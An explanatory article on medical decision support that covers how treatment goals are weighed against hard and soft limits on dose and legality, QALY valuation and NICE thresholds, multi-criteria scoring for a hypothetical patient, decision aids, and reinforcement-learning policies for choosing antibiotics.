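# Medical decision support: weighing treatment goals within hard limits on dose and legality

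## Treatment goals, fixed limits and the systems that advise on them

Medical decision support is software that advises on a treatment decision, checks it or makes it. Hospitals and clinics use it to warn doctors about drug interactions, list the painkillers available to a patient with arthritis, and stop infusion pumps from running too fast. Most treatment decisions require someone to weigh conflicting goals, since the drug that works best may also be the hardest to tolerate or the most expensive. Other options are ruled out before any weighing starts, because the dose is unsafe or the prescription would be illegal.

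Mrs. Gray, an imaginary patient, has to choose a drug. One option is cheap and others cost more. A new drug works better but has more side effects and costs ten times as much. No drug is best in every respect, so she and her doctor have to decide how much extra discomfort and expense the extra benefit is worth.

A choice like hers involves four objectives, meaning things people want more or less of from a treatment and can trade against other goals. The first is effectiveness. *Medical Treatment Decisions* (Mandell, 2026), an entry in the Merck Manual's edition for the public, lists cure, milder symptoms, better function and a lower chance of complications. A drug may achieve only some of these. Blood pressure drugs, for instance, help prevent heart attacks and strokes in people who have no symptoms. Side effects matter according to how likely and how severe they are. Cost may fall on the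 patient, an insurer or a public health system, and people disagree about whose money should count.

Quality of life, the fourth objective, is how well the patient will live while on the treatment. It can conflict with length of life, as when aggressive cancer therapy prolongs life but makes the added time miserable. It also overlaps with the other objectives. Nausea every morning, for example, is a side effect that also lowers quality of life, so a tally that lists it under both headings counts it twice.

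In practice, lists of treatment objectives have more than four items. *Development and initial evaluation of a treatment decision dashboard* describes a prototype screen for patients choosing a non-opioid painkiller for osteoarthritis. Its list started with the items in a brochure from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency: joint pain and swelling, stomach bleeding, liver and kidney problems, and price. Other studies added how quickly the drug brings relief, how the patient takes it and whether it interacts with her other medicines. Most of these fit under one of the four objectives, but a patient who hates injections may care most about how she takes the drug.

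Dolan (2010), in *Multi-criteria clinical decision support*, recommended formal weighing methods for decisions that must combine "hard data" with subjective preferences. A trial can show how often the new drug causes nausea, but not how much Mrs. Gray would mind or what else she would do with the money. Weights, and measures such as the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies a year of life by a rating of its quality, are attempts to put such judgements into numbers.

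### Options that are not up for weighing

Suppose Mrs. Gray had an option not on her list: taking the cheap drug at three times the normal dose. It would work as well as the new drug and still be cheaper, but the dose would exceed the safe maximum and seriously poison some of the people who took it. A decision can account for this danger in several ways, which work differently.

A penalty subtracts points from an option's score for breaking a rule. A triple dose stays on the list with a lower score, and can still rank first if its benefits are large enough. A soft limit triggers a warning that the user can override. A doctor who orders the triple dose sees a message and can either change the order or continue. A hard limit removes the option whatever its benefits, and the ordinary user cannot override it.

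The words "ordinary user" matter in that definition. Hard and soft limits are standard terms for smart infusion pumps, which check the programmed dose of a drip against a drug library, a stored list of drugs and ranges. A nurse at the bedside cannot override a hard limit, but whoever maintains the library can change it, so the limit's soundness depends on who sets it and how. The glossary to *Get smart, Canada* (Sproul and Newman, 2023), a national survey of how hospitals manage these pumps, defines both kinds of limit by ranges that the facility has chosen. A hospital can also choose different ranges for different care areas, so a pump may block a dose on one ward and deliver it without an alert on another.

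A hard stop is a limit built into ordering software that either blocks an order outright or requires a third party to approve it. Some sources use the term more loosely. AHRQ's *Infusion Pumps* (2020) describes a hard stop on a pump as one that prevents the infusion unless the user reprograms the pump. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also counts stops that lift once the user has consulted an expert, such as a pharmacist. Such a stop meets the full definition if the pharmacist can refuse, but it is much weaker if the doctor only has to make the call. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study with prescribers and administrators, a hard stop is an alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. This is weaker still, because a doctor could satisfy the alert by ticking a box, which makes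 it a soft limit.

The law rules out options for a different reason. Suppose Mrs. Gray's doctor thinks a controlled substance would help her but lacks the registration required to prescribe it. (A controlled substance is a drug, such as an opioid or a stimulant, whose prescribing the law restricts because people can abuse it.) The doctor cannot legally prescribe the drug, even though it might be good for Mrs. Gray on all four objectives. Software that checks for unsafe doses needs facts about the drug and the patient, such as her weight or kidney function, but to catch an unlawful prescription it may need facts about the prescriber, the place and the purpose.

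A legal limit on prescribing does not automatically become a hard limit in software. North Carolina's STOP Act limits how much opioid a doctor may prescribe, but health systems there built it into their electronic records in different ways, so some doctors faced a barrier and others a reminder. Prescribers in the interview study described links to the legislation, a yes-or-no question about whether they were complying, and warnings that an order was over the limit. Health systems also used pre-filled orders, typically for three, five or seven days of opioids. One administrator said the alerts were there so that doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that".

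Some requirements can be either objectives or limits, depending on the circumstances. Cost is an objective for Mrs. Gray if she can afford the new drug but would rather not pay for it. It is closer to a limit if her hospital keeps the drug off its formulary, the list of drugs that its doctors may prescribe. Even at the same price, the two cases differ in whether anyone at the point of treatment may decide that the drug is worth it.

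There is a serious argument for keeping such limits few. *The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation* favours compensatory methods, in which a strong result on one objective can make up for a weak result on another, for decisions that depend on the patient's own preferences. It argues that non-compensatory methods fail key requirements for such decisions. A hard limit is non-compensatory by design, so it removes an option even from a patient who knows the risk and might still want it. The argument is strongest when the patient understands the danger and would bear it herself. It is much weaker against a ban on the triple dose, because that dose would be a bad choice on almost anyone's values when a safer drug works just as well.

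### Who decides

Doctors once made many of these choices alone, often without setting out the alternatives. Shared decision-making has largely replaced this in principle, if not always in practice. As Mandell described it, doctors explain which treatments exist and what each is likely to do, and patients explain how they live and what they care about. Doctors then agree on a plan with their patients, "neither dictating to them nor abandoning them".

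The doctor has to do more than list side effects. Mandell gave the example of a new stroke drug that causes bleeding in 2% of patients, compared with 1% for the established drug. Saying that the new drug doubles the risk of bleeding makes it sound dangerous, while saying that it raises the risk by one percentage point makes it sound nearly harmless. Both statements are true, and a doctor who gives only one has partly made the choice for the patient. The doctor also has to judge whether the trial applies, since someone sicker than the people in it may get less benefit from the drug and face more risk. The doctor may also be able to offer a better option, because a different drug or a lower dose sometimes avoids the side effect that was putting the patient off.

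The doctor has to ask the patient how she would weigh a longer life against a better one, how much uncertainty she can live with, and how a given side effect would affect her work or family. When an illness such as dementia or delirium leaves a patient unable to decide, the doctor turns to the next of kin or whoever holds a health care power of attorney.

Elwyn and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, divided the conversation into three steps that a clinician can learn. In choice talk, the clinician makes sure the patient knows there is a choice. Option talk describes the alternatives, often using a decision aid. Decision talk helps the patient work out what she prefers and decide. On this model, people form preferences as they learn what the options involve, which is a problem for any software that asks for preferences on its opening screen. A revision, *A three-talk model for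 shared decision making* (2017), drew on 19 key informants and a survey of clinicians in six specialties, and added a step in which the clinician asks the patient about her goals. The steps are now called team talk, option talk and decision talk, as *Shared Decision Making in the Treatment of Rectal Cancer* sets out.

Patients can have the final say on treatment without controlling which options they are offered. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* looked at meetings where cancer specialists discussed cases with the patient in the room. The specialists usually put forward one option, sometimes two, and told patients which treatments they did not recommend. They also stressed that the final decision was the patient's. That can be true, but a patient who hears about only one option has little left to decide. Advising against a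 treatment also differs from a rule forbidding it, because another specialist might still offer the treatment.

Mrs. Gray can refuse every drug on the list, and her refusal is a hard limit on her doctor, but she cannot require the doctor to prescribe the triple dose. The doctor's agreement would not make an unlawful prescription lawful either. Regulators, legislatures, hospital committees and the people who configure the software set the dose and legal limits outside the consultation.

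### Three kinds of software

Rule-based checks are built into the systems that doctors use to order drugs and the pumps that deliver them. A person writes the rule in advance, for example a maximum daily dose for each drug, and the program compares every order with it, without assessing whether the drug is a good choice. Smart pumps work this way, and nearly all US hospitals now use them, according to *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation. Anyone with access to a rule can read it and predict what it will do. However, it covers only what its writer thought of, and only the orders that pass through it. For this reason, one group of researchers whose work AHRQ reviewed suggested that pumps should open in the drug library by default, so that staff do not program a drip outside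 it.

Other software learns from patient records. Developers use records of many patients' conditions, treatments and outcomes to train a treatment policy, which is a rule that maps a patient's condition to a treatment or dose. One common technique is reinforcement learning, which scores the results of the policy's actions and favours actions that score well. Developers set the treatment goals through this scoring, so if they reward survival alone, the policy will ignore side effects that do not kill. The policy has no maximum dose unless someone adds one, either by penalising higher doses in the score or by removing them from the policy's options.

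Language models are AI systems that produce text, and in medicine they answer clinical questions or draft prescriptions. They can take in a patient's rambling account of symptoms, budget and worries that wouldn't fit a form with fixed fields. Developers usually start by instructing the model not to exceed a maximum dose, but an instruction is not a hard limit, because the model may follow it nearly every time but not always. A hard limit requires something outside the model, such as a rule-based check that reads the drafted prescription and blocks it if the dose is too high.

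How much this matters depends on whether the software advises, checks or decides. When it advises, it proposes and a person chooses. For example, the tool in *The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation* helps people decide whether to see their doctor about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The tool supplies evidence-based ratings, and the user adds personal information. When software checks, a clinician proposes a treatment, and the program passes the order, warns about it or blocks it. When software decides, its output becomes the treatment without a clinician choosing in that case, as in the automated prescribing that Utah is trying out. A system that decides usually needs escalation, which means handing cases it is not allowed to decide to a human clinician.

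The same language model could do all of these jobs, and the boundaries between them are not firm. When a checking system blocks an order with a hard stop, the software has in effect made the decision. Advice that a busy doctor accepts every time is also close to a decision.

Hard limits are most obviously appealing where software decides, because no clinician is there to notice an absurd dose. But a limit that nobody at the bedside can lift also applies in the rare case where it is wrong and the patient needs what it forbids. For each requirement, whether a maximum dose, a licensing rule or a price ceiling, somebody has to decide whether it should be a limit or one more objective to weigh, and somebody must have the authority to set it. Something also has to enforce it, such as code, a pharmacist or a court, though the only enforcement may turn out to be an instruction that the software usually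 follows.

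## Putting numbers on benefit, harm, quality of life and cost

Mrs. Gray has to weigh nausea against money and against six more months of life, but she won't find the exchange rates in a trial report or a price list. Health economists and decision analysts have built two main tools for setting them. With the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), whoever pays for care can compare a single quantity with the price. In multi-criteria decision analysis, each objective is scored separately, and somebody, ideally the patient, decides how much each one counts.

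### Turning quality of life into a number

To calculate QALYs, researchers need a rating for each state of health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. They usually ask people what they would give up for better health, because it is unclear how a simple rating of 70 out of 100 translates into years or risk. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) lists the most common methods as the standard gamble, the time trade-off and discrete choice experiments. In discrete choice experiments, people choose between described states and analysts infer the values from their choices.

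In the standard gamble, an interviewer describes a state of health, such as daily joint pain and trouble with stairs. The person chooses between living in that state for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise causes immediate death. The interviewer varies *p* until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 0.85, the state gets a value of 0.85, because the person would accept a 15% risk of death to be rid of it. People who dislike gambling require a higher *p*, so their ratings come out higher even when they find the state just as bad as other people do.

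The time trade-off measures quality of life by how much time people would give up, rather than how much risk they would accept. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* reports interviews about a severe blistering skin disease, in which members of the UK public chose between ten years in a described state, followed by death, and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varied the shorter period until the person had no preference, then divided it by ten to get the rating. Someone who has no preference between ten years in the state and seven healthy ones rates it 0.7. This method can also distort ratings, because a woman who wants to see her grandchildren grow up may refuse to give up even one year, and so rate her illness at 1 even if it troubles her.

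Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in certain states of health. To value these states, the composite time trade-off, the version now in general use, adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. The interviewer then asks how many of the healthy years the person would give up to avoid the bad ones. Someone who would give up five healthy years rates the state at −0.5.

Interviewing every trial patient this way would be slow, so researchers usually give patients a questionnaire and take the values from the general public. One such questionnaire, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels of severity for each, which makes 3,125 possible states. A value set assigns a number to each state. For the new UK value set, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026),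 in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, ran time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. Each person valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from the health economics society ISPOR. Together they valued 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in the older UK value set, which is based on interviews from the early 1990s, when each question had only three levels. A patient starts at 1 and loses 0.081 for having any problem, 0.069 for some trouble walking and 0.123 for moderate pain, which leaves 0.727. If the pain becomes extreme, she loses 0.386 for it instead of 0.123, and a further 0.269 for having at least one extreme problem, so her score falls to 0.195. The 0.269 deduction applied to 87% of all possible states (Biz,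 Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*).

These deductions reflect the average answers of people who were mostly imagining the pain, and a different set of interviews gives different numbers. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, took questionnaire answers from 7,169 adults and scored the same answers twice, first with the new UK values and then with a disputed set published for England in 2018. The overall averages hardly differed, at 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who called their health very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313. Cheng and colleagues note that there is no external gold standard for judging which set is more accurate. They also cite critics who doubt that researchers can add up different people's stated preferences at all.

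### From ratings to a cost per QALY

Once each state has a value, the formula is short:

QALYs = (q₁ × t₁) + (q₂ × t₂) + … + (qₙ × tₙ)

Here *t* is the number of years a patient spends in a state and *q* is the value of that state. Two years at 0.5 count the same as one year in full health.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mrs. Gray would live 10 years on drug A, the cheap one, at an average quality of life of 0.70. On drug C, the new one, she would live 10.5 years at 0.72.

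- Drug A: 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 QALYs
- Drug C: 10.5 × 0.72 = 7.56 QALYs

Drug C yields 0.56 more QALYs. Nearly two thirds of the gain comes from the extra six months and the rest from the slightly better quality of the first ten years. If the drug also costs £14,000 more over her lifetime, each QALY gained costs £14,000 ÷ 0.56, or £25,000. Health economists call this the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. This calculation omits the discounting that real analyses apply to later costs and benefits.

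The ratings of 0.70 and 0.72 are population values. A patient who finds drug C's side effects hard to bear might accept 0.70 for life on drug A but rate life on drug C at only 0.65. For her, drug C yields 10.5 × 0.65 = 6.83 QALYs, which is fewer than drug A yields, so drug C is the worse choice even if it is free. The two drugs yield equal QALYs if she rates life on drug C at about 0.67. Drug C can therefore be wrong for an individual patient even when £25,000 per QALY is a fair average across thousands of patients.

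A payer still has decent reasons to use the average. It spends other people's money and cannot run a separate appraisal for each patient. Using the average also does little harm to the patient at 0.65 if the payer approves drug C, because she can still choose drug A. But refusing drug C takes it away from patients who would have rated it far above 0.72.

### What the payer will spend

In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. It compares each medicine's cost per QALY with a range, which rose from £20,000 to £30,000 to between £25,000 and £35,000 on 1 April 2026. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how committees used the old range. They normally recommended a medicine that cost less than the lower figure. If the cost fell between the two figures, they also considered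 factors such as uncertainty in the evidence and how innovative the medicine was. They did not regard a medicine above the upper figure as cost-effective. Drug C, at £25,000 per QALY, would have been in the middle of the old range and is now at the bottom of the new one.

NICE can recommend medicines above the upper figure. *HOW HAVE NICE COMMITTEES APPLIED THE NEW COST EFFECTIVENESS THRESHOLDS*, by Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, examines 12 medicines that NICE recommended after the change. It places one below the range, two at its lower end, five in the middle, three at the upper end and one above it. Of 13 medicines recommended under the old range a year earlier, two were at the upper end and none above. These samples are tiny and include only recommended medicines, so they can't show the cost-effectiveness levels at which committees refused. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE applies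 a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.

The range works like a soft limit for a committee. But if the committee refuses a drug, its decision is much closer to a hard limit for a doctor, who cannot routinely prescribe the drug on the NHS however well it would suit her patient.

In principle, the range should reflect what the NHS gives up elsewhere when it pays for a new drug. If other services could produce a whole QALY with the same £14,000, other patients would lose more health from funding drug C than Mrs. Gray gained. But neither the old range nor the increase came from measurements of this kind. The government announced the increase in December 2025 as part of a trade deal with the United States on pharmaceuticals, according to *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body. NICE believes the government should decide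 the level of health spending in a tax-funded service. It expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

On 27 August 2026 NICE switched to the new UK value set for the EQ-5D, a less publicised change that may matter more for some patients. NICE had argued in its consultation that values from the early 1990s probably no longer reflected what the public cares about. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that anxiety, depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less.

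Biz and colleagues estimated the effect by rerunning the models behind 39 past NICE decisions with the new values. For the 17 cancer decisions, the cost per QALY fell by an average of 11.1%. For 11 treatments of other diseases that improved quality of life without lengthening it, the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. With that increase, a treatment that cost £25,000 per QALY under the old values would cost about £40,000 per QALY under the new ones, with the same price and trial results.

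This happens because the new scale gives most states of poor health a higher value and puts the values closer together. For example, a treatment might move patients from 0.40 to 0.70 on the old scale, while the new scale might put the same two states at 0.55 and 0.75. An extra year in the worse state would then be worth 0.55 instead of 0.40, so drugs that prolong life would look better, but the improvement would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.30, so drugs that only relieve symptoms would look worse.

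Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned on the ABPI's behalf that patients could lose access to some medicines. The ABPI's members sell those medicines, but its review of 71 appraisals showed the same general pattern as the work that NICE relied on. OHE raises the more awkward point that the new values tend to favour more time over better quality, whereas many people put quality first when researchers ask how the health service should treat patients near the end of life. In the interviews behind a value set, people think about their own health instead.

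### The objection from disability

US law restricts the use of QALYs in public coverage. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or how much it pays. The ban also covers any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but in doing so Medicare may not treat an extra year of life for an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than a year for someone else. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services bars every organisation the department funds, including the state Medicaid programmes that insure people on low incomes, from denying or restricting care by using a measure that gives less value to extending life because of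 disability.

These rules are meant to prevent cases like the following. Two people would each gain ten years from the same heart drug. One is otherwise in full health, so she gains 10 QALYs. The other has a spinal injury and a quality of life rated at 0.6 in the value set, so she gains 6. A payer that spends up to £25,000 per QALY would pay up to £250,000 to treat the first person but only £150,000 to treat the second. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, has campaigned against QALYs for this reason. Critics add that the ratings come from the general public, while people with disabilities often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do.

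Defenders reply that bodies like NICE appraise a drug for everyone with a given condition and do not rank individuals, so both heart patients would get it. This reply works well for heart disease but poorly for muscular dystrophy, where nearly everyone who might take the drug is disabled and each added year counts as less than a full year.

Another defence is that disabled people need the quality adjustment. If payers counted only years of life, a drug that ended chronic pain without prolonging life would appear to have no benefit. Payers also have limited budgets, so a payer that stops using QALYs still has to refuse some treatments, perhaps by a method that nobody can inspect.

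The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private US non-profit, also reports a measure that offers a possible compromise. This measure gives every added year of life the same value, whoever lives it, and still credits improvements in quality during the years a patient would have lived anyway. The heart drug then scores the same for both people. The drawback is that a drug scores no better for adding comfortable years than for adding miserable ones.

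The results from Biz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. Giving poor health a higher value makes added years in poor health count for more, as the critics want, but it also makes relieving poor health count for less. The case against discounting added life seems strong, but it gives no reason to ignore improvements in quality of life. The wording of the 2024 rule leaves room to count them because it covers only the value of longer life.

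### Scoring the options for one patient

Multi-criteria decision analysis can use a patient's own priorities, instead of a population average, when she is choosing between available drugs. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* divides the analysis into eight steps: defining the decision, choosing the criteria, measuring, scoring, weighting, adding up, testing for uncertainty and reporting the result.

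Suppose Mrs. Gray has a third option, drug B, which costs more than drug A and has the mildest side effects. Her doctor scores each drug from 0 to 100 (best) on each objective. Quality of life here means only "convenience", or how well the drug fits into her day, because the other rows already cover symptoms and side effects. All the numbers are invented.

| Objective | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
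| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | 0.40 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Freedom from side effects | 0.24 | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| Convenience | 0.20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Low cost to her | 0.16 | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| **Weighted sum** | 1.00 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 60.8 |

The weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Drug B has the best total. The triple dose of drug A was not scored because a hard limit had already ruled it out.

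Mrs. Gray sets the weights through a method called swing weighting. Her doctor asks her to imagine a drug that matches the worst of the three on every objective, then to choose which objective she would move from worst to best first. She picks effectiveness, which gets 100 points. Moving side effects from worst to best matters 60% as much to her, so side effects get 60 points. Convenience gets 50 and cost gets 40. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives the weights in the table.

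A weight therefore applies only to a particular range, and "how important is cost to you?" is a bad question unless it gives the range of costs. If the most expensive drug cost her £5 a month more than the cheapest, cost would deserve almost no weight. If the difference were £500 a month, cost might deserve the most weight.

Converting measurements into scores also requires care. IMI PROTECT's *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA-Deterministic)*, from a European project on weighing drugs' benefits and risks, describes a model that converted trial measurements into scores from 0 to 100. Most of the conversions followed a straight line, so each extra unit counted the same. For PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection, the participants chose a curve because a straight line did not reflect the cases' clinical importance.

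Cost in the table means what Mrs. Gray pays herself. Most of the extra £14,000 for drug C would fall on the NHS or an insurer, so including it would overstate her cost. A payer's accounts may understate her cost by leaving out her bus fares and lost wages. *Medical Decision Making Using the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Dolan, 1989) separated total cost from patient cost in a model that compared seven antibiotic regimens for a young woman in hospital with a kidney infection. The weights came from 61 practising clinicians rather than from the patient.

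Before relying on the ranking, the doctor should check how easily it changes. If Mrs. Gray moves 0.05 of weight from side effects to effectiveness, drugs B and C tie, and if she moves any more, drug C ranks first. The ranking depends just as much on the evidence. If the trial overstated drug C's effectiveness and the true score is 75, its total drops to 54.8 and it comes last. The doctor can sensibly treat B and C as close, with the choice depending on how much Mrs. Gray minds side effects.

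Broekhuizen, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues did this testing by computer in *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients using probabilistic multi criteria decision analysis* (2015). They compared three hypothetical antidepressants and a placebo, using weights from an earlier panel of patients. Drugs A and B had imaginary trials of 7,000 people each, and a promising new drug C had one of 100. The program drew weights and trial results at random from their plausible ranges, ranked the options, and repeated this 10,000 times. Drug C had the highest average score, 0.54 against 0.51 for drugs A and B and 0.15 for the placebo, but it did not come first in 27% of the runs. When the researchers treated the trial results as exact, that share fell to 18%.

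They also ran the model with weights from five clinical experts. The patients had given response (symptoms falling by half) a weight of 0.46 and remission (recovery from the episode) a weight of 0.19, while the experts gave them 0.01 and 0.69. With the experts' weights, drugs A and C tied. Five experts are too few to represent the profession, but a gap that wide is a good reason to ask whose weights a piece of software uses.

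*Decision Making with Prostate Cancer* applies the approach to a real choice between treatments with different cure rates and chances of side effects, which play out over many years. Its model compares the treatments for the individual patient. The timing of the outcomes makes this comparison harder than the one in Mrs. Gray's table. Surgery can leave a man incontinent or impotent within weeks, while the death it might prevent could be fifteen years away and might never have come. Two men with the same tumour and the same odds could reasonably choose differently, so a single table of weights for all prostate patients would be wrong for at least one of them.

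Some people don't want to do sums in a consultation, and *Multi-criteria clinical decision support* also covers simpler methods. A balance sheet lists the pros and cons of each option. With even swaps, a patient compares two drugs by asking what change in one objective would make up for a difference in another. If Mrs. Gray would pay £30 a month to avoid drug C's nausea, she can treat the two drugs as equal on nausea, add £30 to drug C's monthly price and compare the remaining differences.

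### Whether decision aids help

A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out a choice, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out which matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest review of these aids from Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care across 71 decisions.

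People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge about their options. They were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They also felt better informed and clearer about their own values. The reviewers had high certainty in all these results.

The evidence is less certain for the result that matters most for Mrs. Gray. People with decision aids were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their own values, but only 21 of the 209 trials reported this outcome, and the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate. Regret about the decision did not differ between the groups, which is reassuring about harm, though better-matched choices might have been expected to reduce regret. The reviewers also want more research on costs and on whether patients stick with what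 they chose.

The trials provide little evidence on whether the arithmetic itself helps. Decision aids include both leaflets with a few questions about values and programs that calculate a weighted sum, such as the prototype for multiple sclerosis drugs in *Patient decision aid based on multi-criteria decision analysis for disease-modifying drugs*. The review pools results across many kinds of aid, so its averages cannot be attributed to weights and scores in particular.

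Doctors often worry that decision aids will lengthen consultations. In eight trials, consultations in which the clinician and patient used the aid together ran 1.5 minutes longer on average. When patients used it beforehand, consultation length did not clearly differ in the five trials that measured it.

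## How algorithms and language models balance treatment goals

Mrs. Gray could see and change the weights in her table. Software that learns from patient records also uses weights, but its developers usually set them during training, long before her visit.

To train a treatment policy on such records, developers write a formula, called the reward, that turns what happened to each patient into a number. A program then searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward formula determines how much a side effect counts against a benefit, but a doctor using the policy may never see it.

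### Choosing an antibiotic

A doctor treating a urinary tract infection has to pick an antibiotic before knowing which one will work, because growing and testing the bacteria in a laboratory takes several days. Second-line antibiotics, which act on a broad range of bacteria, are more likely to work. But heavy use of them breeds resistant bacteria, which makes later patients' infections harder to treat.

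Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, trained policies to make this choice. They used 15,806 specimens from 13,682 women with uncomplicated infections, collected at two Boston hospitals between 2007 and 2016. The policies chose among four drugs, two first-line and two second-line, and the reward had two parts:

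reward = ω × (1 if the drug works, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × (1 if the drug is first-line, otherwise 0)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. An effective first-line drug always scores 1, and an ineffective second-line drug always scores 0. An effective second-line drug scores ω, so the closer ω is to 1, the more readily the policy selects one. The weight can be converted into a threshold that a doctor can judge. The policy should switch to a second-line drug only when doing so raises the chance of success by more than (1 − ω) ÷ ω, which is about 14 percentage points if ω is 0.88 and about 9 if ω is 0.92.

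The researchers trained on specimens from 2007 to 2013 and tested on 3,941 later ones. Here is how two of the resulting policies compare with the doctors' own prescriptions.

| | Drug did not work on the bacteria | Second-line drug chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy leaning towards effectiveness | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy leaning towards first-line drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |

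Both policies did better than the doctors on both objectives. Because an earlier method only minimised the predicted chance of resistance, it chose second-line drugs almost every time, which no hospital could accept.

This comparison is unusually reliable because the laboratory had tested every specimen against all four drugs, so the researchers could also assess the three that the patient never took. However, a laboratory test of resistance doesn't show whether a patient would have recovered. The scoring also penalizes every second-line prescription, even when the doctor avoided a first-line drug because of an allergy.

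Boominathan and colleagues also let the policy defer a case to the doctor. Deferring earned the reward for the doctor's chosen drug plus a small bonus, so the policy scored higher by choosing a drug itself only where doctors tended to choose badly. In the cases it kept, it reduced ineffective treatment by 2.0 percentage points when it deferred 45% of cases and by 3.1 points when it deferred 85%. This is a kind of escalation in which the policy learns when to hand a case over instead of following a prewritten list.

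### Fixed weights or a menu

The Boston researchers trained a policy for each of many values of ω and proposed that practitioners choose from the set. Fixing the weight in advance is simpler and treats every patient alike, but it leaves a value judgement to the developer. With a set of policies, the people affected can see what they would give up under each compromise before they commit to it. This suits patients who only work out what they want once they know the options.

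In the antibiotic case, a hospital could reasonably fix ω for everybody instead of offering a menu, because the second objective protects other people and a patient choosing for herself has little reason to give up any effectiveness. Mrs. Gray's choice between nausea and symptom relief is different because both affect her.

A good menu contains the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that no other option matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Removing the rest costs nobody anything, provided the list of objectives is complete and the estimates are right. It might seem that trying every possible set of weights would find all the Pareto-optimal options, but it can miss some. Suppose three drugs have these scores, where *w* is the weight on relief:

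| | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong drug | 1 | 0 | *w* |
| Middle drug | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gentle drug | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* |

The middle drug is Pareto-optimal, since the strong drug has worse side effects and the gentle drug gives less relief. It scores 0.4 whatever the weights, but the other two drugs score *w* and 1 − *w*, so one of them always scores at least 0.5. The middle drug is therefore never recommended, even when it would suit a patient who can't tolerate the strong drug's side effects and gets no relief from the gentle one.

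This is partly because tossing a coin between the strong and gentle drugs averages 0.5 on each objective, which is better than 0.4. A weighted sum gives that average the same score as a certain 0.5 on both. The average may be what matters for a hospital treating thousands of patients, but Mrs. Gray takes one drug, and the coin would leave her with either no relief or the worst side effects.

One way around this is to require every option to score at least 0.3 on both objectives. Only the middle drug would qualify, but somebody would have to justify the 0.3 threshold. Her doctor could also question the scores. If the first bit of relief matters most to her, a score of 0.4 undervalues it, and a score of 0.6 on each objective would rank the middle drug first whenever *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

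*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) states that a policy that maximises a weighted sum of goals is Pareto-optimal, but that some Pareto-optimal policies do not maximise any weighted sum. How much this matters depends on the problem. Boominathan and colleagues also tried capping the share of second-line prescriptions and maximising effectiveness under the cap, a method that can reach compromises a weighted sum misses. It did about as well as the weighted sums. A policy can reach an intermediate average over thousands of patients by giving different drugs to different women, so the weighted sums probably missed few compromises.

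Another approach is for the policy to offer a set of acceptable treatments and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. A method that Lizotte and Laber published in 2016 keeps a separate estimate for each objective instead of adding them up. At each decision, it compares the available treatments on all the objectives, discards those that another treatment beats, and returns the rest. Comparing treatments is difficult in a long illness because the value of today's treatment depends on which acceptable treatment the patient picks next month.

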